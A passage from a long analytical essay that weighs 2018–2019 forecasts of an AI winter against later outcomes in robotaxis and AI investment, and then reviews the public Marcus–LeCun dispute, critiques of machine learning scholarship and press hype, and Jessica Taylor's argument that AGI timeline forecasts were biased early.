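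His evidence about driverless cars was much better, because the cars had to work on real streets. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed for several seconds to consistently identify what was in front of it. Nvidia had promoted using one network to turn camera images directly into steering, but its test car couldn't go ten miles without a person taking over. Tesla's Autopilot couldn't recognise traffic lights.

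By October, Piekniewski had more setbacks to report. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was having trouble with left turns and merging onto freeways. A source at General Motors, which owned Waymo's rival Cruise, had told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule". Chollet had tweeted that progress in deep learning looked the slowest in five years, although about a hundred times as many people were working on it as in 2014.

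Yet the leading conference on neural networks had just sold out within minutes. Piekniewski answered that hype is a "lagging indicator", so enthusiasm would last for a while after the technology had begun to disappoint. That may be true, but it meant that high attendance couldn't count against his forecast, even though low attendance would have supported it. He was more careful about particular facts. His October post described Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that reinforcement learning had long failed to beat, as still unsolved, and three days later he added a note that OpenAI had beaten it.

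In *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, Piekniewski (2019) wrote that "the AI bubble is bursting". Two makers of home robots, Jibo and Anki, had closed. Ontario's government had cut its spending on AI, including money for Hinton's Vector Institute, and Piekniewski called this the "first serious frostbite" of the winter. He also quoted Sam Altman telling an audience that OpenAI had never made any revenue and planned to build a generally intelligent system, then ask it how to repay investors. Piekniewski concluded that OpenAI had become "a total scam". OpenAI didn't need Altman's plan, absurd as it sounded, because it began selling access to GPT-3 a year later.

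### DeepMind's losses and a count of papers

In August 2019, news came out that DeepMind had lost $572 million in a year and more than $1 billion in three. Marcus wrote an essay about it for *Wired*. According to *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, an article in Ng's newsletter *The Batch*, Marcus acknowledged that the losses could be an investment in research. But he thought the lack of a payoff suggested that deep reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, was a dead end and was taking money from better ideas, such as ones based on cognitive science. He warned that investors might abandon AI if investments like DeepMind didn't start to pay off.

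One reader replied that Google had $120 billion in cash, enough to cover DeepMind's annual losses at the time for about 210 years. The laboratory's future therefore depended on its owner's willingness to keep funding it rather than on its own finances. Another reader pointed to DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which later won two of its researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That success justified the investment better than anything DeepMind had done in games. It doesn't quite answer Marcus's complaint about reinforcement learning, since the protein system learned mainly from known structures.

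A different kind of evidence had appeared in January, when Hao (2019) reported on a study by *MIT Technology Review* in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. The magazine had downloaded the abstract of every paper from 1993 to November 2018 in the AI section of a large online archive and counted the words. Words such as "logic" and "rule" had become less common relative to "data" and "network". Neural networks had overtaken other machine-learning methods in the 2010s, and reinforcement learning had been growing for a few years.

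These trends did not suggest that deep learning was ending. The suggestion that it "may soon come to an end" came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who thought a different technique had dominated each decade. In his account, neural networks dominated in the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, expert systems and related methods in the 1980s, and two statistical methods in the 1990s and 2000s, before neural networks returned in the 2010s. He expected another change in the 2020s.

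The archive covered only the last three of these periods. For the first two of those three, Hao describes "steady competition" between several methods, which doesn't fit the idea that one technique dominated at a time. The pattern was therefore weak grounds for a forecast, but Futurism's *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End* dropped Hao's "may" from the headline. In *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Derby blog post from the same month, Self (2019) answered "probably yes" when asking whether the bubble was about to burst. Seven years into the 2020s, the leading systems are still deep networks.

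### Driverless cars and radiologists

On 22 April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told investors that he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". According to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019), he expected more than a million in 2020. These would be customers' own cars, which they could send out to collect passengers, and Tesla would take 25 to 30% of the revenue. He said new Teslas already had the necessary equipment and needed only a software update (Fortune, 2019). Tesla's shares fell 3.9%.

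Piekniewski thought the promise had no chance of being kept. An OpenAI researcher had tweeted in support of Tesla's method of training networks on data from its customers' cars. Piekniewski replied that dangerous situations are so rare that half a million cars might not record enough of them. Training also reduces the average error, so a network can have a very low average error while getting nearly all the rare cases wrong. And the rare cases keep changing, partly because people behave differently around automated cars.

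In *AI update, late 2019*, Piekniewski (2019) predicted "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none until at least the end of 2023. He expected nothing really usable by 2025, even if somebody made a scientific breakthrough. Without one, he thought driverless cars would probably remain a "pipe dream" for decades, except perhaps for slow services in small areas such as university campuses.

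He was right about Tesla, which began a robotaxi trial in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car and offered the public rides without one from January 2026. In *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, 刘 (2026) reported that only about 20 cars were running unsupervised in June 2026, although Musk had planned a fleet of 500 by the end of 2025. In August, Bonk (2026) was still cautious in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* about whether the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors.

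The fleet then grew quickly. According to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026), by late November Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, two-seat Teslas with no steering wheel or pedals, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of the number Musk promised, and it came six years late. Tesla also had to build a special car, although Musk had told owners that their existing cars would do the job.

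Piekniewski was wrong about the rest of the industry. Waymo reached its fourteenth city in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The same data show that nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger. For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationwide (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo's total is over 200 million miles, while Tesla's is 10 million and may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

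Waymo's cars operate only within mapped areas, as Piekniewski expected, but those areas now include much of several large cities. The cars also carry laser sensors that measure distances directly. In May 2019 he pointed out that such sensors solve most of what Tesla was trying to solve with AI. Waymo's success is therefore good evidence that driverless taxis are possible, but weaker evidence that a network trained on camera images would have been enough.

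People still help Waymo's cars remotely. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some stopped and requested confirmation from remote staff. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Brooks also encountered a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a load sticking out. He stood in the road to stop it until, he believes, a remote worker sent it another way.

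Such cases help explain why a convincing demonstration can come many years before a usable service. *The prospect of an AI winter* summarises a later argument by William Eden, who also forecast a winter, that reaching 99.9% or 99.99% reliability is far harder than reaching 90% or 99%. Small error rates add up over a ride, as they did over the robot hand's 43 steps. A car that handles 99% of junctions correctly could look excellent in a short video, but it will complete only 61% of 50-junction rides without a mistake, compared with 99.5% for a car that handles 99.99% correctly.

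The best-known promise about radiology came from Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Piekniewski wrote in November 2019 that "it turns out we actually do" need them, though he admitted that he didn't follow the subject closely. Ten years after Hinton's remark, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, so his advice was bad. That doesn't settle his claim about accuracy, because a program could read some scans better than a radiologist without being able to do the rest of the job.

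### Brooks's scorecard

Piekniewski put dates only on his forecast about Teslas. Rodney Brooks had been more systematic. On 1 January 2018, he published a long list in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) and promised to review it every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen either "by" a certain date or "no earlier than" one. Five of the predictions concern deep learning and its reputation.

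| Prediction | Brooks's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start to complain about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Already true when he wrote |
| The technical press starts to report those limits | By 2018 | Happened in 2018 |
| The popular press starts to say that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Happened in January 2019 |
| Investors realise that adding deep learning to a business idea is not enough | No earlier than 2021 | Hard to test |
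| People agree on the "next big thing" beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | In dispute |

Brooks's record is less impressive than it looks. The first deadline had passed the day before he published, and he said at the time that the complaints had already begun. His third prediction was right about the press, which was itself wrong about deep learning. He also said that nobody could know exactly when the fourth had come true.

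In January 2026 Brooks judged that his whole list, which also covers cars, robots and space travel, had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic. He repeated the five items that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), without further comment. By then he had graded every prediction dated before 2030.

Brooks counts large language models as the "next big thing" and dates their arrival to 2023, the earliest year in his prediction. He had also said that the idea behind it would already be in published papers, and Google researchers had introduced the transformer in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year and had "no idea it would be LLMs". Early in 2023 he still thought the next big thing might be hybrid systems.

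But Brooks had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and a language model is a deep neural network that learns by backpropagation. He explains in the same January post that language models are made from such networks, with many more layers. In another essay, he puts them at the end of a single line of development that runs from the neuron models of 1943 through the image networks of 2012.

In his defence, he says his predictions were about how fast ideas, hype and products spread, and language models did replace image recognition as the thing everyone talked about. If that is all he meant, the prediction came true but doesn't show whether deep learning was reaching its limits. If he meant a new method, it hasn't arrived, though his prediction allows until the end of 2027. Either way, language models are evidence against the critics who thought the field needed a different method before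 it could have another boom.

Brooks is stricter about driverless taxis. He had predicted that no major city would have a service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. He accepts that Waymo now offers something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early, but says it is not what companies had promised, because people help the cars. His objection is partly fair, since the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But his narrow reading of this prediction favours him, as does his loose reading of the one about the next big thing.

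He does admit some clear mistakes. He had expected a conversational program with a long-term memory by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic. A more recent mistake was his January 2026 claim that Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, was years away from realistic deployment. By December, Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas.

His prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 looks safer. In the summer he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, and argued that it couldn't then grow fivefold in a year. It has already reached 14, so it would need to grow about 3.6-fold, which is still unlikely. "No earlier than" predictions are generally easier to get right, because any delay makes them more likely to come true.

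### The money since 2019

The main reply to the winter forecast was that AI now brought in revenue. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article in *The Batch*, agreed that the hype was excessive and that a severe shortfall in earnings at major AI companies could turn the press and the public against the field. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before. But the article saw little sign of a winter. Companies were making significant revenue from AI, research depended less than ever on governments, and researchers knew the weaknesses of deep learning and were working on them.

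The point about governments was a good one, because the winter of the 1970s had begun when a few public agencies cut their budgets, and by 2019 no agency had that much power over the field. The point about revenue was true of companies like Google, which used deep learning in products that already made money, but not yet of OpenAI, as Altman had admitted.

Investment has since grown enormously. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported plans for 2026 totalling as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. In October 2026 The Next Web reported Bloomberg's estimate that those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

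Talk of winter has continued. In October 2025, *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) called the new mood a "cold snap". A year later, AI shares fell sharply. The Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in two months, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters said investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

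An AI winter requires funding and interest to drop sharply, and so far neither has. A fall in share prices alone is not enough, because prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and a company can lose a quarter of its market value without cancelling any experiments. Nvidia reported in the middle of the sell-off that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, according to Xinhua.

Funding could still drop, and *The Batch*'s argument from revenue is weaker than it was. The Next Web reported that the building boom had left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than their businesses brought in. A company with 30-year leases can't easily stop paying if its customers want less AI than it expected. But spending would have to fall very far to reach its 2018 level. If the four largest spenders cut their planned 2026 spending by 90%, they would still spend about $74 billion a year, eight times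 what venture funds put into AI start-ups in 2018. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to be useful.

Even a crash on that scale would not vindicate Piekniewski's forecast. He wrote in May 2019 that the bubble was already bursting, and anyone who stopped funding deep learning on his advice would have missed everything from GPT-3 onwards. Most booms end eventually, so the forecast should be judged on its timing and its reasons. He argued that bigger networks had stopped bringing worthwhile gains and that driverless cars would not work. If companies now cut spending because they have built more data centres than customers will pay for, while the models keep improving, the crash will have a different cause from the ones he gave.

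A crash would support him better if customers gave up on AI because it was too unreliable to use, and research funding then stayed low for years, as it did in the 1970s. A crash could also support the exaggeration claim, but mainly against the companies that made promises in the 2020s. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis had already failed by the end of 2020, regardless of what happens to share prices.

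## How was the dispute conducted in public?

Marcus thought that public criticism could help prevent another AI winter, because investors who hear realistic claims have less reason to feel cheated later. Many of the researchers he criticised disliked his approach. In November 2018 they argued with him on Twitter for about a week, much of it about who may criticise deep learning, where, and on what terms. The same arguments continued throughout 2019.

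### The exchange of November 2018

The dispute began with an interview Bengio gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He said he did not want to forget deep learning, but that researchers needed to extend it "to do things like reasoning, learning causality, and exploring the world". Marcus tweeted the passage and added that it was "not unlike what I have been saying since 2012 in The New Yorker". The following week, he wrote in *Nautilus* that he had expected only a few retweets.

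Zachary Lipton, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, replied, "Saying it louder ≠ saying it first." He said Marcus could not claim credit for distinguishing reasoning from pattern recognition, and asked him what solutions he had. Marcus answered, "But I did say this stuff first, in 2001, 2012 etc?" Steven Hansen, a research scientist at DeepMind, thought Marcus should make his case through the field's own channels instead of the press.

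LeCun's replies were sharper. Marcus welcomed him to "the symbol-manipulating club" and challenged him to say what he disagreed with in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. LeCun welcomed Marcus to the deep learning camp in return, and challenged him to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". He conceded that "the ability to criticize is not contingent on proposing alternatives", but wrote that a person who wants credit for a solution has to propose one.

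The Next Web (2018) collected some of the other tweets. On 24 November Marcus offered to eat his hat, or give money to charity, if anyone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy". Two days later LeCun wrote that it was "quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something" and that the interesting question was what. By 27 November they were discussing StarCraft. LeCun said that Facebook's program for the game was largely rule-based, and Dietterich doubted that it counted as part of Facebook's working software. LeCun also asked Marcus, "I'm defensive? I don't need to be. But why are you so offensive?"

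Judea Pearl also joined the dispute. His mathematical argument about causes was directly relevant to Bengio's remark about "learning causality", but The Next Web mentioned his tweets without quoting any.

Marcus and his opponents described the week very differently. In Nautilus, Marcus wrote that LeCun had falsely accused him of hating deep learning and had denied his right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. In February, he said in Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019) that LeCun was "trying to shut me up basically" and was attacking his credentials instead of his arguments. LeCun's remark about making a career of criticism was personal, but he had said outright that critics do not need to offer an alternative, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to silence them.

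Lipton and others thought Marcus was claiming to have been first. Marcus implied in his tweet that the field had only just accepted his view, but they thought it had held that view for years. Lipton wrote in 2019 that he liked Marcus and agreed with many criticisms of the field, but that Marcus was himself "partial to speaking rosily of nearish-term AGI", about which Lipton was much more sceptical.

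### Four rules for critics

The replies to Marcus implied four rules. A critic should offer an alternative, publish at conferences rather than in magazines, avoid claiming credit for what others have already said, and name someone who holds the view being criticized. People who invoked one rule did not necessarily accept the others.

The argument for asking critics to offer an alternative is that every method has weaknesses, and an engineer choosing between methods needs to know whether another would do better, which a list of faults doesn't show. In the first round, in January 2018, LeCun said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations, Synced reported. Marcus recommended hybrid systems, but he admitted a year later that what he wanted did not exist yet. Requiring an alternative, however, would stop people from reporting any fault that nobody knows how to fix. It was useful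 to know that BERT could not tell who had called whom, whether or not anyone had a better network to offer.

LeCun's clarification resolves most of this problem by separating criticism from credit. In his view, Marcus was free to say that networks needed variables and rules, but Evans and Grefenstette deserve the credit for the hybrid that learned Fizz-Buzz because they built it. That seems fair, but it does not settle who deserves credit for noticing the problem, which is what Marcus and Lipton were arguing about.

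There is also a good argument for Hansen's preference for the field's own channels. Conference reviewers can check an experiment, and other researchers can answer it on equal terms, whereas few readers of the *New Yorker* could judge whether Marcus was right. Some of the best support for Marcus's views came from research papers, and he himself cited Lake and Baroni's experiments as evidence that his 1998 results still held.

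But the promises he objected to had appeared in magazines and newspapers. Few of the executives who read Ng's one-second rule would have seen a rebuttal at a machine learning conference. Such conferences also had little room for general criticism. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) noted that a typical conference paper takes a problem, presents an algorithm and reports results. They argued that conferences should also accept critical writing, and admitted that they had an interest in saying so.

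Of the rules, Marcus had most clearly broken the one about credit. He wrote in Nautilus that, as far as he knew, he was the first to say, in his 2012 article, that deep learning would not be a panacea. He saw Bengio's interview as an important change of view, or at least of framing, but Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had already called for complex reasoning in their 2015 *Nature* review.

Marcus cited the same review as an example of hype because it contained almost nothing about limits, but he misquoted it. The review called for new paradigms to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols "by operations on large vectors", and he left out "by operations", which turned the sentence into nonsense. He was still right that the review proposed replacing symbols, and that it did not cover how badly networks perform outside their training data. Researchers could therefore fairly say they had known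 about the problem with reasoning all along, but the review is poor evidence that they had been open about generalisation.

"Everybody knows that" is a good answer to a critic's claim to have made a point first, but it doesn't rebut the point, because it concedes that the critic is right. It also doesn't help people outside the field. If newspapers report that a system can reason, somebody still has to correct them, even if specialists all know that it can't.

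In an exchange about the strange poses that Alcorn and colleagues had used to fool image networks, Marcus told people to "stop pretending that the problem of object recognition is solved". One critic replied, "Name me one researcher who is pretending?" LeCun joked that Facebook had a huge team "pretending" to work on image recognition, and that 6,500 people had "pretended" to attend that year's main computer vision conference.

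This was a fair challenge, because it is easy to refute a view that nobody holds. Four months earlier, Lipton and Steinhardt had described a paper that reported better than human performance on ImageNet but carefully limited the claim to that test. Other papers were less careful, and a popular article then described image classifiers in general as "surpassing human abilities". Their clearest example of pretending therefore came from a journalist, though some researchers had contributed to it.

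The rule makes it difficult to criticise an impression many people create together. If each paper describes its successes and leaves out its failures, readers will get the wrong idea even though no researcher has said anything false. Naming people also makes quarrels more personal, but it lets them answer. When Marcus named names in an essay a year later, LeCun objected to a paragraph based on a 2015 report in *Wired*. Marcus looked into it, decided that the headline might have misrepresented LeCun, and removed the paragraph.

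### Criticism from inside the field

Lipton and Steinhardt released their paper attacking the standards of machine learning research in July 2018, between the two rounds of the quarrel with Marcus. They described four bad habits: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify what had caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress readers, and using words that overstate what a system can do.

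One example of the first habit concerns *batch normalisation*, a popular technique that makes networks easier to train. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. Later researchers repeated this explanation as fact, although some newer work suggested that it was wrong. On the causes of improvement, Lipton and Steinhardt cited a study of language models that traced a series of published gains to better adjustment of settings, rather than to the newer designs that had received the credit. With proper adjustment, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 outperformed all the newer ones.

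Their example of needless mathematics was the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method of adjusting a network's weights. The paper included a theorem about a simpler kind of problem than training a deep network, and the proof turned out to be wrong. Their example most relevant to the public dispute was the term "reading comprehension", which researchers had applied to a set of questions about news articles. Of those questions, 73% could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. People who heard that a machine was good at reading comprehension would have imagined a much harder task.

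These complaints are at least as damaging to the field's reputation as a tweet about Bengio, and the suggested remedy for each habit was "don't do it". Yet the objections that Lipton and Steinhardt report from early readers were about the pace of research, not about their right to speak. Some readers argued that a fast, careless process might make more progress than a slow, careful one. Their example was the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which combined several techniques without testing each separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but these readers thought it would have been a pity to delay the result. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted the example and replied that their standards usually required only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing.

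Sergey Ioffe, one of the two inventors of batch normalisation, gave feedback on the draft, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Outside the field, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed his readers to the paper in a September 2019 post that also discussed machine learning papers that read like advertisements. *pAI/MSc* (2026) lists Gelman's post and cites the paper alongside other work on research standards.

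Lipton and Steinhardt were better received than Marcus partly because they were more polite. They wrote as "insiders offering a critical introspective look, not as sniping outsiders", criticised their own papers by name, and otherwise chose examples from established researchers who could defend themselves. They also asked for less, since a researcher could accept everything they said and carry on with deep learning, only more carefully. Marcus was telling researchers that the method they had built their careers on could not reach its goal without symbols, which would have been unwelcome however politely he said it.

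Lipton and Steinhardt quoted Drew McDermott's 1976 warning to AI researchers: "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble".

### Press releases and reporters

Both camps blamed the press for some of the exaggeration, and both thought researchers had encouraged it. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that reporters like descriptions that make programs sound human. One article had called a simple network a "simulated brain". In Lipton's experience, investors were sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research had been in the news, so a suggestive name could be worth money. As a PhD student, Lipton had complained about such coverage in a post called *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*.

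Marcus's essay *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in *The Gradient* on 30 November 2019, examined three recent stories. In one, *The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2 and described its answers as "unedited", although a journalist had picked each one from five candidates. If GPT-2 gave a coherent answer 30% of the time, at least one of five would be coherent 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tweeted that the answers were more coherent than those of many people. He later issued a correction, but the first tweet got about 75 times as many retweets.

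Another story was about OpenAI's robot hand. The *Washington Post* reported that the researchers said they had not "explicitly" programmed the hand to solve the Rubik's Cube, then explained in a correction that OpenAI had worked on handling the cube, not on solving it. The third story was about a neural network that could reportedly solve the three-body problem (working out how three objects move under one another's gravity) 100 million times faster than existing methods. The network only approximated the answer, for objects of equal mass in a much simplified version of the problem.

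Marcus also criticised how researchers used favourable coverage. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had tweeted one judge's fairly kind verdict on an essay that GPT-2 wrote for a youth competition. Another judge had said the essay "does not fundamentally answer the question nor present a single novel idea". Readers could find this criticism through Brockman's link, but most people who see a tweet don't follow its link. OpenAI's briefings had also helped produce the earlier headlines about GPT-2.

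These are good examples of exaggeration, but Marcus chose them, so they can't show how common it was. The figure of 75 to 1 comes from a single pair of tweets and counts retweets, not readers. His suggestion that a similar ratio might apply to the physics story was a guess. He also had interests of his own, since he was running a robotics company and had just published *Rebooting AI*.

One of Marcus's examples also looks weaker now. In 2015 *The Guardian* reported, after an interview with Hinton, that Google was on the brink of developing algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. Marcus observed that four years later machines were still a long way from natural conversation. He was right, and "on the brink" was an exaggeration in 2015. But ChatGPT appeared three years after his essay, so Hinton had predicted the field's direction better than Marcus acknowledged.

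Marcus proposed that every paper and news report should discuss limits, and he listed six questions to ask about a new result, including whether a "reading system" really reads, whether the public can try the system, and, if it is supposedly better than people, which people and by how much. He compared hype to overfishing, in which each fisher gains by catching more until the fish run out. A researcher gains attention and funding from an inflated story, but the whole field suffers if investors lose faith.

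Reporters also shaped the quarrel. The Next Web presented the November exchange as a boxing match and jokingly introduced Gary "Down with Deep Learning" Marcus, a description of his views that he had spent the week denying.

### What they actually disagreed about

LeCun and Marcus agreed on more than readers of that article would have guessed.

| Question | Marcus | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Is deep learning useful? | Yes, "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems" | Yes |
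| Will it be part of general intelligence? | Yes, as one tool among many | Yes, it "will be part of the solution" |
| Is anything missing? | Yes, above all symbol manipulation | Yes, but he called it an open question what |
| Is it serious that networks misread overturned buses? | Yes, a "moment of reckoning" | He compared the pictures to Picasso paintings |
| Are researchers open about limits? | Rarely, and then only vaguely | He said he told the public constantly how far AI had to go |

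LeCun had evidence for the last point. He had said in an interview that "in terms of general intelligence we're not even close to a rat". He also denied that AlphaGo was a significant step towards general intelligence. Marcus could hardly have made these points more strongly, but he complained that in such statements LeCun didn't say which problems deep learning would fail on or why.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about words. LeCun defined deep learning as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", which covers anything that learns by backpropagation. The Fizz-Buzz system would therefore be deep learning by his definition and a hybrid by Marcus's. The two men also disagreed about whether a machine needs built-in machinery for handling symbols, a factual question that experiments can help answer. In November they argued much less about that question than about who had said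 what first.

Marcus and LeCun had once discussed deep learning calmly. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that before their 2017 debate at New York University he sent LeCun a list of points on which he thought they agreed, and LeCun accepted it. They had a pleasant dinner afterwards. LeCun had also called Marcus his favourite critic. By this account, the friendship ended when Marcus published his appraisal of deep learning in January 2018 and LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong". After LeCun won the Turing Award, a photograph of both men circulated with Marcus cropped out.

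Marcus was sometimes harsh too. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, in December 2018 he accused deep learning's supporters of an "imperialist" attitude. His relations with LeCun were at their worst in late 2022, when there was brief talk of a libel suit. After ChatGPT came out, LeCun began to criticise the hype about language models and to point out the limits of making them larger and their poor grasp of the physical world. Marcus wrote that he would not disagree with a single word, and that he was ready to make peace if LeCun was.

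## Were forecasts of human-level AI biased towards early dates?

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor argued in an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" that money, fear and social pressure were pushing forecasts of AGI towards early dates. Taylor was a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. As evidence, she quoted the tweets that Marcus had received in November 2018. But most of the dates that researchers gave at the time were not early.

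### The dates on offer

The best-known survey took place in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group got an almost equivalent question about every *occupation*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from two months after Taylor's essay. Its definition was easier to meet because machines only had to outperform the typical paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

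| Who answered | When | What they dated | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| A smaller group of them | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2138 |
| 18 prominent AI figures | 2018 | AGI | 2029 to 2200, average 2099 |
| Machine learning researchers | 2019 | Machines better at over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |

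A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 77-year gap between the first two answers is a reason not to take any of these dates too literally.

The third row comes from the journalist Martin Ford, who asked each person he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) to name a year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Five of the 23 declined, according to The Verge, and only two let him publish their names with their guesses. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, chose 2029, and Rodney Brooks chose 2200. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines in 2029 to be about as smart as a mouse.

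OpenAI's leaders sounded much more optimistic, though they were vague about dates. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, Sam Altman said his goal was to create "broadly beneficial AGI" (The Irish Times' *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*). Greg Brockman said that OpenAI was about "five orders of magnitude" from being able to build a neural network as big as the human brain. The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* took this to mean a computer 100,000 times as powerful. At the tenfold annual growth OpenAI had measured in 2018, an increase of that size would take five years. But a network as big as a brain need not be as intelligent as one, and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the newspaper that AGI was "not going to be a single box".

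### Taylor's argument

Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, and that publishing them would help other people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. She then described four pressures that could keep such claims in circulation.

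The first was money, because founders who are optimistic about their projects raise more of it, and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, but no such simulation appeared. OpenAI had a similar motive. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019) reports that the company had set up a for-profit arm that limited its first investors' profits to 100 times what they put in. That offer appeals only to people who think the company might become enormous.

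The second was fear of rivals. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to create AI by running logic programs on large numbers of processors. This frightened the Americans. A group of US companies formed a joint research corporation in Texas, and the Defense Department started a large programme whose goals included self-driving tanks. By 1992 Japan's project was winding down, having cost about $400 million without meeting its main goals. Some American computer scientists then said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government funding. Taylor heard something similar in discussions of AI risk, where people argued that they had to build AGI first because others would not make it safe.

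That fear also justified the third pressure, secrecy, which prevents outsiders from checking the reasons behind a forecast. A well-regarded person in the field had discouraged Taylor from writing about the technical arguments at all, on the grounds that it might speed up AGI.

Fourth, she argued that the field punishes critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, arguing that the AI methods of the time were inadequate. Seymour Papert dismissed a third of it as "gossip", and Herbert Simon resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public. Taylor thought the replies to Marcus showed the same attitude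 in a milder form. If critics have to propose another route to AGI before attacking an existing one, every acceptable criticism gives people a new reason to expect AGI soon.

Taylor concluded that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. But she said she was not claiming that deep learning was a minor advance, that AGI was certain not to arrive within 20 years, or that most of the people involved were consciously lying. She thought experts should still judge the technical arguments on their merits.

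Her historical examples are suggestive, but she chose failures. The Apollo programme also had a near deadline, a feared rival and a vast budget, and it reached the Moon on time. Both of her examples from AI's past date from when symbolic methods were dominant, so the pressures she described would apply to whichever method was in fashion.

### The replies

Zachary Lipton answered that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He already agreed with Marcus about reasoning, and had objected to Marcus's claim to have made the point first. Taylor added notes to the essay acknowledging this. She wrote that some of the people she quoted were arguing against early dates, but that their rules for criticism still favoured such dates. This considerably weakens her fourth point, because Dreyfus's opponents had expected rapid progress and wanted to protect that expectation, whereas Lipton and LeCun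 both thought AGI was far off.

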